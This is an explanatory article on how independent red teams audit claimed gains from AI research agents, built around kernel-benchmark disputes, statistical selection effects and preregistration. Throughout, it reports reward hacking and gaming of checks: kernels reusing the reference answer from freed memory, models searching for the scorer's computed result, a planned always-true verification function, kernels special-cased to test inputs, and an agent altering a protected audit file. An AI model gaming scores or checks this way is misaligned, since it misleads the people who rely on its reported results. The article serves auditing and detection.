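# Adversarial auditing of claimed improvements by independent red teams

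## Why a higher score does not settle a claimed improvement

In adversarial auditing, people outside a project are asked to prove its claimed improvement false. In AI research, the claim is usually that a new method, model or policy does better than a named baseline by a stated amount under stated conditions. Such a statement is a *claimed gain*. Many claimed gains now come from *research agents*, AI systems that propose a change, run an experiment, read the score and try again with little human help. These agents produce more scored attempts than their owners can read, and some of the best scores come from faults in the scoring. Auditors try to find those faults before anyone relies on the result.

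### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a research agent that writes kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Most developers never write kernels because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, supplies them. Sakana originally claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x faster than native and compiled kernels in PyTorch", as quoted by Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 401*.

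Sakana also published the kernels, and within days outsiders who timed them found that one, advertised as 150 times faster than PyTorch, ran about three times slower. In a passage they later added to their technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a Twitter user called @main_horse helped to identify the cause. A memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels bypass the check for correct answers.

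Sakana's statement does not explain the mechanism, but *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a pattern that fits it well. A checking script runs PyTorch's own version of a calculation, runs the new kernel on the same input, and compares the two outputs. If the script frees the GPU memory holding PyTorch's answer without wiping it, the new kernel may get the same memory for its own output, with the right answer already in it. A kernel that computes nothing then passes the check and runs in almost no time.

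The company apologised. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), it said it had hardened the evaluation code, would revise its results, and had found that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company wrote that the memory exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases" in its technical report, but "a number of cases" in its public statement. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia story, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the chief executive's preliminary estimate of the true gain was 10% to 100%, which means kernels between 1.1 and 2 times as fast.

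The team had taken precautions. Halfacree notes that it had already thrown out some early results after catching the system reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also write that they checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and for exploitative code. Six days before the launch, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had described a suspiciously fast kernel that got its answer from the reference solution's memory. METR discarded that result. This type of fault was therefore public knowledge, and the developers were looking for such faults, but it was people outside the team who found it in Sakana's code.

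### Proxy, goal and baseline

Every dispute of this kind has the same parts. The *goal* here was neural networks that run faster in ordinary use. An agent cannot test that after each attempt, so it works against a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that cannot be scored directly. Sakana took its proxy from *KernelBench*, by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, a set of 250 tasks. The script feeds random inputs to the new kernel and to the baseline, checks that the outputs match, and then computes

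speedup = (running time of the baseline) ÷ (running time of the new kernel).

The agent used this number to guide its search. For each task, it generated four kernels at a time with a group of language models, then tested and timed them. It put up to five correct kernels back into the prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for more. Ten rounds gave 40 kernels per task.

A kernel can raise the ratio without serving the goal in several ways, of which the memory exploit is the crudest. A weak *baseline*, which is what the new method must beat, can also raise the ratio. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal, so the product needs only one multiplication per entry of the ordinary matrix. The reference code computed the full matrix product anyway, which takes N times as many multiplications for a matrix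 with N rows. The February report lists a speedup of 57 times on this task. A kernel that scales the rows gives correct answers and beats the baseline, but a PyTorch user could have fixed that baseline in one line.

Another task ends, apart from a fixed rescaling, in a softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they sum to 1. Here each list has only one number, so the answer is always 1 and the expensive calculation before the softmax is irrelevant. In a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) print a kernel that simply writes in the 1, for a speedup of almost 124 times. They call this cheating, though the shortcut is valid for the task as written. The speedup is worthless as evidence about the goal, since no useful network would apply a softmax to a single number.

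The choice of baseline can turn a speedup into a slowdown. The February report compares each kernel with PyTorch's native code and with the output of PyTorch's compiler, which optimises code automatically. On layer normalisation, a routine rescaling step, Sakana's best kernel ran 7.84 times as fast as the native code but 0.69 times as fast as the compiled code, so a developer who already used the compiler would have lost speed by switching.

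The size of the claimed gain also varied by source. The announcement gave speedups of 10 to 100 times, but the report's table gives a median speedup of 1.34 over native PyTorch across all 250 tasks. The abstract's figure of 1.52 is the median over only the 186 tasks where the agent at least matched PyTorch, which excludes the failures. Of the eight kernels highlighted in the report's tables for basic and fused operations, six belong to tasks that the later paper lists as compromised. When Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of their agent and excluded such tasks, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49, so some improvement remained, roughly as large as the median in the original report.

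### Why search finds the faults

*Reward hacking* means raising a score in a way that does not serve the goal the score was meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward, and NIST, the US standards agency, still describes it as training that converges on unintended solutions with a high reward. But reward hacking also occurred in Sakana's system, which trained no model and only generated candidates and kept the fast ones.

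Suppose, for illustration, that one kernel in a hundred happens to trigger a fault in the scoring script. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 does so is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. With 400 attempts it is 98%. Over 250 tasks with 40 attempts each, the expected number of false successes is about a hundred. A correct kernel might score 1.5 and one that skips the work might score 100, so choosing the highest score would select the false one whenever it appears. In Sakana's loop, the false kernel would also return to the prompt as the fastest example for the models to imitate. Attempts are then no longer independent, and the real odds of a false success are higher than those calculated here.

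Searching more raises both the chance of finding a real improvement and the chance of finding a spurious one. Where real gains are small and hard to find, spurious ones fill the top of the ranking, even if no one intends to deceive.

Some recent cases look deliberate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 model responding to a request for a fast kernel with code that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning in which a model plans to make a verification function always return true. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that models also exploited the evaluation on realistic code-optimisation problems. Whether an exploit was deliberate matters a good deal to a developer deciding how to train or deploy a model,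 but an auditor of a claimed gain can usually leave that question for later, because the speedup is false either way.

### What a red team does

A *red team* is a group of people or AI systems whose task is to show that a claim is false. An *adversarial audit* is the examination they carry out. A red team is *independent* if the party making the claim does not choose, pay, limit or silence it, and if the team does not share that party's blind spots. Three better-known kinds of checking overlap with adversarial auditing, and people often mistake them for it.

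Replication repeats the same measurement to check the result. For example, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* attempts to reproduce METR's finding that some models often cheat on a set of research-engineering tasks, using the task most open to cheating. Replication is good at catching lucky results and clerical errors but poor at catching a fault in the measuring instrument, because the replicator normally uses the same instrument. Rerunning Sakana's kernels through Sakana's script would probably have confirmed the 150-fold speedup.

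In a compliance audit, the auditor checks a thing against a rule. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language (2026)* used this kind of audit to choose which of Sakana's kernels to compare with its own system's on 59 problems. For each problem, it went through the supposedly correct kernels in Sakana's archive from fastest to slowest and chose the first that its detector did not class as gaming the benchmark or as only calls to PyTorch. It took the speedups from Sakana's figures without running the kernels, so a kernel could satisfy the rule and still be slower than reported.

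Peer reviewers judge work by reading an account of it. Lange and colleagues prepared their later paper as a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers at such a conference can object to a weak baseline or a missing experiment, but they seldom have the time or hardware to rerun the code. The memory fault was in the evaluation script, so someone who read only the manuscript would have had little chance of seeing it.

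The outside users conducted an informal adversarial audit in February 2025. They suspected that the number was wrong, chose their own way of timing the code, and looked for where the claim would fail. Nobody had hired them, and Sakana had no say in what they published. They did depend on the company to release the code, because they could not have tested the speedups with only the report.

### When no true score exists

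The Sakana dispute was settled because anyone with the same GPU and an accurate clock could check whether a kernel returned the right numbers and how long it took. It is harder to settle the matter when an agent reports a gain in the fairness of a hiring system or the well-being of an app's users. An auditor can still show that the proxy is easy to game, for instance that users give happier survey answers after the app rewords the questions. But more careful testing won't reveal the true amount of well-being, and two competent auditors may disagree about what would count as more of it. Similarly, a hiring system can select men and women at more equal rates while its error rates for the two groups become less equal, and people who care about fairness disagree about which of these matters. In such cases, auditors have to examine whether the measure was a good choice as well as whether the measurement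 was accurate.

### The order of work

An audit starts with the wording of the claim. "10 to 100 times faster" is hard to refute until someone specifies the tasks, baseline, hardware and inputs. Someone also needs to save a copy of the original wording. The web address of Sakana's original announcement now leads to Sakana AI's abstract of the revised paper, so a reader who wants the first claim must look for it in quotations such as Clark's. The two sides also agree in advance on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether they may publish whatever they find, because the claimant has a strong incentive to reopen those terms once a refutation looks likely.

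The auditors then order their attacks from least to most effort. They begin with stress tests, in which they repeat the measurement with a stronger baseline, different inputs or a fuller count of the resources used. If the gain remains, they try the method on held-out tests, which the agent never saw and could not optimise against. They then look for counterexamples, valid cases in which the gain vanishes or reverses. If the goal has no answer key, they must also check whether the proxy is a reliable measure of it. At any stage, the owner of the claim can widen the search by offering a bounty, a payment promised in advance for a valid refutation.

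If the auditors refute the claim, the claimant must withdraw or narrow it. If they don't, they have to report how hard they tried and how likely they were to find a real flaw. They can estimate that likelihood by having known flaws planted in similar work and counting how many they catch. Failure to refute a claim gives some reason to believe it when the team catches nine in ten planted flaws, but very little when it catches one in ten.

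## Stating the claim so that it can be refuted

Nobody can refute "the agent improved X", because whoever made the claim can answer any bad result by saying they meant something else. A claim with numbers in it can have the same problem. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program Orcetra, which tries standard machine-learning models on a table of data and keeps the best. They had compared it with FLAML and AutoGluon, two established programs for the same job, on 513 public datasets at 60 seconds each, and Orcetra came first on 57.1% of them. When they repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets under stricter rules, Orcetra's share of wins on those fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over either rival was too small to distinguish from chance. The original result depended on conditions that nobody had written down, although its arithmetic was correct.

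### What to fix before the attack

The first item is the method, because "the agent improved X" may refer to the agent's final program, the idea behind it, or the agent's ability to produce such programs. A claimant can specify a program by saving its exact code or model weights. Specifying an idea takes a written description that other people can implement from scratch, and the gain may shrink when they do. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs from fixed descriptions of ideas for classifying tabular data. They picked the winners on one part of the data and scored them on another, alongside twelve new programs written from each description. Under two ways of running the agents, the winners beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points, and the new programs by 0.10 and 0.35, counting a penalty for programs that failed. A few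 tasks account for most of that difference, which was about 0.03 points or less on the median task. In August 2026, Anthropic applied methods devised by AI agents to models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target, so it needed the gains to come from the ideas themselves.

A claim about the agent itself concerns a whole procedure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which candidate looked best on one sample from that of how well the search would do if someone reran it and used its output on new data. One good program can't settle the second question, because it comes from a single run.

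The claim should state the baseline's version and settings. In the Orcetra comparison, AutoGluon ran without an optional component and so skipped one of its neural models on every dataset, which can only have hurt its results. The claim should also give a rule for choosing cases, rather than a finished list, so that an auditor can draw new ones. Someone also has to enforce the budget. Orcetra let each model finish before checking the time, so with a 60-second limit it took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the lost lead to unequal computing resources.

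They also had not specified the smallest gain that would matter. Any difference above one part in a million counted as a win, and on the classification datasets Orcetra's median lead over the better rival was 0.10 percentage points. If a user would not change programs for less than half a point, the claim should be that the gain is at least half a point.

The claim should also name any side effects that would cancel the gain. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own instructions, but no change may raise costs above 1.5 times the current level. One proposed change raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the score on a second set unchanged, but it cost 2.02 times as much, so the system rejected it. Ganesan adds that the gain was within the noise. Without a preset limit, it would have been easy to decide afterwards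 that the gain justified the extra cost.

The last item to specify is what counts as a valid refutation. One case slower than the baseline refutes "never slower than the baseline" but not "faster on average". The two sides also have to agree how to count crashes and timeouts, or each will count them in its own favour.

With all this filled in, Orcetra's claim might be that a saved version of Orcetra is at least half a percentage point more accurate than a fully installed AutoGluon 1.5.0 on more than half of the classification datasets in a named collection. Orcetra must choose its model without access to the test rows. An outside timer stops both programs after 60 seconds on five processor cores, and neither may use more than 8 gigabytes of memory. An auditor refutes the claim by testing both programs on 200 of those datasets, drawn at random, and finding that the 95% confidence interval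 for the share on which Orcetra leads by at least half a point lies entirely below one half. The half point, the memory limit and the 200 datasets are illustrative.

### Preregistration and sealed scoring

A written claim is no safeguard if its owner can change it after seeing the results. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies of how AI agents behave, and most of it also applies to claims of improvement. Researchers using it record the exact model version and prompts, limits on tokens and retries, the main outcome, the decision rule, and how they will treat malformed or refused answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

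Some economists have objected that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can search through set-ups until one works and leave no record of the rest. This argument applies even more strongly to research agents, because their job is to search through set-ups.

In sealed scoring, the claimant must commit to a final output before anyone reveals its score, and ideally an outsider holds the test material. Ning and colleagues froze their program choices at 12:28:58 on 2 October 2026 and began the final scoring at 12:30:11. The same team did both, so readers have to trust its log.

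### Why the best of many trials needs a new measurement

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are all as good as the baseline, with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on its own random sample of 400 questions. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in one score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 76% on average. The agent reports a gain of six points, although no method is better than the baseline. On 400 new questions, the top-scoring method's expected score is 70%.

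Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of trials: Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the best of 4 at 1.03 standard errors above the average and the best of 16 at 1.77. They also give a formula for methods that differ in quality:

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the multiplier just described (2.65 for 150 trials). If the real differences vary as much as luck does, h² is one half and σ is about 3.2 points. The best of 150 methods then looks about 8.6 points better than the average one, and half of that lead is real.

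Both calculations assume that luck affects each method's score independently. In practice, an agent usually scores all its candidates on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. Only luck that the candidates don't share can put one ahead of the others. Using the simple argument, Zhang and Zhao predicted that picking the best model on the test data would inflate Orcetra's accuracy by up to 1.30 points. The inflation they measured reached 0.27 points.

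The overstatement can also be much larger. Hu and Tang had language models write four new versions of their own instructions each round and keep the best one if it beat the current version. After up to 20 rounds on the same 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 test questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unseen questions did not rise. No standard correction covers both this case and Orcetra's, so somebody has to measure the gain again.

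Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the selection had never used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain in their experiments, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

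The claimant should also report how many attempts preceded the winning one, because readers can't infer that number from the winning score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

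*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, combines these precautions in its Discovery Certification Protocol. The protocol is for research agents that report a result after a series of experiments. The claimant registers the task, model, tools, budget, baseline, starting information, scoring rule and statistical analysis before the run. The agent commits to one final output, A*, before the sealed scores come out. The audit then has up to three stages, called gates.

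Gate 1 tests whether the output is usefully better than the baseline b:

LCB[μ(A*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ_min

Here μ is the average score over the registered test cases, and δ_min is the smallest useful gain. LCB is the lower confidence bound, the lowest value that remains plausible after allowing for chance. An output that beats the baseline by 6 points, with a lower bound of 2 on that gain, passes if δ_min is 1 and fails if δ_min is 3.

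Gate 2 tests whether the original agent needed its experiments to reach that score. Fresh agents get the same model, tools, budget and background, and every web page that the original agent saw. They cannot see the history of its run or take new measurements. If any of them produces a valid output, by any method, that scores within a small tolerance of the original, that refutes the claim to a discovery, but the gain over the baseline can still be real. In a packing problem, the original agent raised the score from 0.9140 to 0.9349, and a fresh agent reached 0.9363 with no feedback. If no fresh agent succeeds, the number of failures gives an upper limit on the chance that the next one would (4.7% after 96 failures).

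Gate 3, an optional test, checks whether feedback from experiments helps. Pairs of fresh agents start from the same saved point in the run. One agent in each pair receives true measurements and the other receives neutral messages with no information, and the auditors compare how often each group reaches the target. They also compare two neutral messages on problems that need no measurements, in case the wording affects the agents.

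Two of the audits used real data, one on the resistance of yacht hulls (Yacht) and one on radar returns from the upper atmosphere (Ionosphere). Each agent had to complete a table showing how well 16 versions of a data-analysis program perform. The agent was given two entries, could measure eight more, and had to predict the other six. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how well the table reproduces the effect of each single change to the program.

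| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Original agent's score | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Score needed to count as a recovery | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Best fresh agent without measurements | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Recoveries without measurements (Gate 2) | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Recoveries with true feedback (Gate 3) | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Recoveries with neutral feedback (Gate 3) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
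| Verdict on Gates 1 and 2 | pass | pass |
| Verdict on Gate 3 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The zeros at Gate 2 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the evaluator copies each agent's measured values into its table and the fresh agents had none to copy. Adding the original agent's eight measurements to the baseline table raises the score to 0.30 for Yacht and 0.43 for Ionosphere, without any skill in prediction. The control sessions checked only that agents could copy a marker from one file to another, so they do not show that the fresh agents could find a good answer.

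The Gate 3 counts matter to anyone who wants to use the agent again. The Yacht table does score 0.77, but when new agents continued from the starting point with true measurements, fewer than a third of them reached that score. The result is therefore good evidence about this one table but much weaker evidence about the agent.

A verdict of *pass* means that every registered check succeeded. *Refuted* means that a fresh agent recovered the result or that some required condition clearly failed. *Inconclusive* covers both statistical uncertainty and an incomplete audit. Ionosphere's Gate 3 was statistically uncertain, since the advantage from true feedback could plausibly have been as low as 0.09 and the registered rule required at least 0.30. The Yacht audit was incomplete because an agent altered a protected file during the comparison of neutral messages. An audit on images of dried beans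 was also incomplete at first, because an agent had left an extra file in a reserved folder. Ning and colleagues relaxed the rule after they had seen the Gate 2 scores, which turned the verdict into a pass. They report both verdicts and rightly call the second exploratory, since a rule changed after the scores are known no longer protects against wishful choices.

They ran all these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. A certificate would require an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the sealed test and countersign the records. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to certification, since the model sessions for the Yacht audit cost $39.23.

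### A record that was out of date

When the claim is "better than the best known result", the baseline is a public result that someone has to look up. In October 2026, Ganesan gave the Infinity Machine a general instruction to improve on an open problem and did not intervene again. One agent chose the problem of finding the largest set of 16-bit strings that remain distinguishable after any two bits are deleted from each. It cited a 2026 paper for a record of 215 strings and wrote the scoring program.

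Before the search began, a second agent audited the task. It found a public leaderboard with sets of 216 to 223 strings, downloaded the largest and confirmed that it was valid. The system rejected the task, and the first agent corrected the record from 215 to 223. The search then failed to find a set of 224, and the result was reported as a tie. The audit cost $1.32. Ganesan writes that without it the search would have "beaten" 215 with a set no better than those already public. That is likely, though nobody ran the search from the uncorrected starting point.

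The auditing agent was not independent, because it belonged to the same system as the agent it checked. The system's checks also missed a worse fault in the next run. That run's task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the agent that wrote the task entered the scoring range backwards. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks confirmed that the scoring program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but none tested whether a network with fewer comparisons scored higher. That test takes a minute with two known networks. The fault did no damage, because no agent found a network of 179.

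### Drawing the scope narrowly

A claimant who fixes the claim in advance still chooses what to claim. A company can search for the tasks, baseline and budget where its method wins, then register exactly those. Vaccaro considers a version of this objection and gives a simulation that shows how much results can vary with the choice of settings. The simulation tested whether an irrelevant number pulls language models' estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it, so a researcher could choose three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

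She replies that registration at least shows readers which combination the researcher tested, and that the record of earlier trials shows how the researcher arrived at it. Researchers can also register a range of conditions, with a rule for combining the results, and must then report all of them. This works well against hidden selection. A dishonest claimant can still leave trials out of the record, but logs might expose the lie.

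Making the conditions visible in the registration helps less when the number is quoted without them. Sakana's report included the median speedup of 1.34 from the start, but the announcement gave 10 to 100 times. Visible conditions also can't make a narrow claim useful. A gain on twelve hand-picked tasks may survive every audit and still be worthless to a user with a different task. The claimant can reasonably choose which population the claim covers, but the auditors should draw the test cases from it, and any statement of the gain should name the population in the same sentence as the number.

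## Stress tests: changing the baseline, the inputs and the costs counted

Once the two sides have agreed on what is being claimed, the auditor begins with stress tests, changing one condition at a time. Each change tests a different suspicion about where the gain came from. If the baseline looks weak, the auditor substitutes a stronger one. If the method may depend on peculiarities of the test data, the auditor tries different inputs. Rerunning with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, shows how much of the gain was luck. If the claimant credits a particular component, the auditor can remove it and see whether the gain disappears. The auditor can also measure resource use that the score leaves out, such as memory.

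If a red team changes the baseline and the inputs together and the gain disappears, it can't tell which change was responsible. Testing each change alone shows this, and testing both together shows whether their effects overlap.

### A kernel that returned its input

In May 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford ran such a test in *KernelBench-Verified*. It covered GPU kernels, the kind of small program that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer wrote. They gave the 250 KernelBench tasks to seven language models. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted.

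One KernelBench task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The benchmark drew its test inputs at random between 0 and 1, so none was negative and the correct output was always identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input untouched if it had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the dimensions used in the test, and ran a real ReLU kernel otherwise. It passed the test with a measured speedup of 374 times.

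To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues checked each kernel's answers on four versions of the inputs:

- the original numbers
- the numbers multiplied by 3, which can expose overflow and accumulated rounding error
- the numbers multiplied by 0.01, which can expose faults near zero
- the numbers multiplied by −1, which exposes any assumption that inputs are positive

ReLU should return all zeros on negated inputs. The GPT-5.5 kernel returned the negative numbers instead, so it failed. More kernels failed on negated inputs than under any other change.

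A kernel can also fail on the new inputs because of an ordinary bug rather than because the model exploited the test, though the failure is just as bad for the claim. Another GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting one large number from another of nearly the same size, a well-known source of rounding error. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, within the permitted 0.001, but reached 0.236 on the tripled inputs.

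The four versions also missed some shortcuts. One task multiplies together a row of 32,768 numbers, storing every intermediate product. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes too small for the computer to represent and turns into zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped there and left zeros in the remaining places, for a speedup of 4.3 times. Zhang and colleagues class this as an exploit, and they found it only because they had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that had passed and still beat PyTorch. The answers are right for finite numbers, since zero times any of them is zero, but the speed depends on the test values. With numbers close to 1, the kernel would have to work through far more of the row. The team used the altered inputs only to check answers and timed every kernel on the original ones, so no choice of multiplier could have exposed this speedup. Auditors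 should also time kernels on the altered inputs.

### The stronger baseline

Nvidia's recent GPUs contain circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, PyTorch uses them only if the programmer switches on a mode called TF32, which takes one line of code. TF32 rounds numbers more coarsely and can speed up large matrix multiplications up to eightfold. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32 off, so a model could write a kernel that called Nvidia's matrix library with TF32 on and appear to beat PyTorch by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues switched TF32 on for the baseline too.

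With both changes, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The average is a geometric mean, in which a kernel twice as fast and one half as fast cancel out. The other models scored between 0.47 and 0.80.

These figures refute the claim that the models' kernels are faster than PyTorch on average. The kernels can still be useful, because GPT-5.5's beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the tasks, and a developer who times both versions can keep PyTorch for the rest.

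### Which change removed the gain

The team measured the speedup with the hidden inputs alone, the stronger baseline alone, both and neither. On single-operation tasks, the hidden inputs alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding the stronger baseline cut it to 0.90. On tasks that chain several operations together, the stronger baseline alone cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it by only another 0.03.

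They also counted the tasks that each change affected. Changing the baseline affected a task if at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup on that task. The hidden inputs affected a task if at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs but failed on another version of them.

| Tasks | Baseline only | Hidden inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
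| Chains of operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Whole networks (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Share of all 250 | 21.2% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 64.8% |

Among the single operations, no task was affected by both changes, so an auditor who tried only one would have missed every task affected by the other. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplication and a related operation, convolution, while the easy shortcuts were in simple functions such as ReLU. Among chains, however, five of the seven tasks that failed on hidden inputs were also sensitive to the baseline. The last column can include tasks with large losses, because a task on which every model lost 40% of its speedup would still count as unaffected.

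A stricter test can also make a result look better. When the team reduced the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose without any kernel becoming faster, because it covers only correct kernels and the tighter limit had disqualified 16 tasks, many of them slow. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, avoids this problem by giving every failed task a speedup of zero. The auditor can also compare results under both limits on the same tasks.

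As a control, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 then averaged 1.63 on the chains of operations. They conclude that the models can produce real gains by *fusion*, which means doing several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to travel to and from memory. That is plausible, but the control also changed the prompt and permitted ten times as much error. The share of chains that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 84.5%, and the average again covers only the solved chains.

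### Removing tasks instead of changing them

Lange and colleagues used a blunter method in the 2025 paper that introduced robust-kbench, their own stricter set of kernel tasks. They left some KernelBench tasks out of the average, which cut the average speedup of Sakana's newer agent from 3.13 to 1.49. They excluded a task as exploitable if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where a wrong answer can pass as a rounding error, or if its outputs hardly changed when the inputs did. They also excluded any task whose PyTorch code a language model judged wasteful. These rules removed 19 of the 100 single operations and more than two thirds of the 100 chains of operations, most of them solely on the language model's judgement.

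The two averages cover different tasks, so they don't show that half of the original gain was false. Excluding a task removed any real speedup on it as well as any spurious one. One of the excluded tasks is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. PyTorch's version runs seven kernels in a row, and Lange and colleagues list the baseline as inefficient. Zhang and colleagues kept the same task and present GPT-5.5's fused kernel, which is 8.5 times as fast, as an example of genuine optimisation.

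Sometimes, however, the only remedy is to exclude a task. The correct output of three KernelBench tasks is zero for every input, so changing the inputs cannot expose a kernel that just writes zeros. GPT-5.5 wrote such kernels for all three, with speedups of 34 to 235 times, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the tasks.

### Costs the score leaves out

KernelBench's score counts only time. Zhang and colleagues also recorded each kernel's peak memory, the most it occupied at any moment, because a faster kernel is useless if the GPU runs out of memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch. Its kernels saved memory on 82% of single operations but only 36% of whole networks, which are closest to what people run.

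Searching for a faster kernel also uses money and GPU time, which Lange and colleagues estimate at $5 in model fees per kernel plus up to two hours on four GPUs. A kernel that runs 1.49 times as fast saves about a third of the running time, so it would have to replace about 24 GPU-hours of work to save as much GPU time as an eight-GPU-hour search used. A busy data centre runs that much work quickly, but a researcher who trains one small model may never do so.

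A kernel is also just one part of a larger program, so if it accounts for 5% of the running time, making it twice as fast shortens the total by only 2.5%. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore installs each generated kernel in the software that companies use to serve language models. It measures how long users wait for the first piece of an answer and for each later piece, and whether the model's accuracy has changed. The timing program runs as a separate process that the kernel cannot reach. This comes closer to measuring the intended improvement than timing the kernel alone, and blocks many known exploits, because work that a simple timer misses still delays the answer.

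### Removing the supposed cause

A score can be accurate while the explanation for it is wrong. In June 2025 Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, about a model known as HRM that had only 27 million parameters, compared with a language model's billions. HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Sapient credited HRM's success to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow planning module guides a fast module that handles details.

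ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested both the score and the explanation. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which it published that August, reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles. Some drop was to be expected because nobody had matched the hidden and public puzzles for difficulty. ARC Prize judged the result impressive for such a small model.

It then replaced the two modules with a transformer with the same number of parameters, the standard design for language models, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. That gap probably overstates the modules' benefit, since the transformer used less computation and nobody had tuned its settings.

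Most of the gain came from an outer loop, hardly discussed in the paper, that feeds the model's answer back in for another try. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. ARC Prize also removed most of the training puzzles, leaving only the worked examples from the 400 puzzles used for testing. The score fell to 31%, so HRM had learned mainly from the examples attached to the test puzzles. The answers were never in the training data, so this is not cheating, but it falls far short of a general ability to reason.

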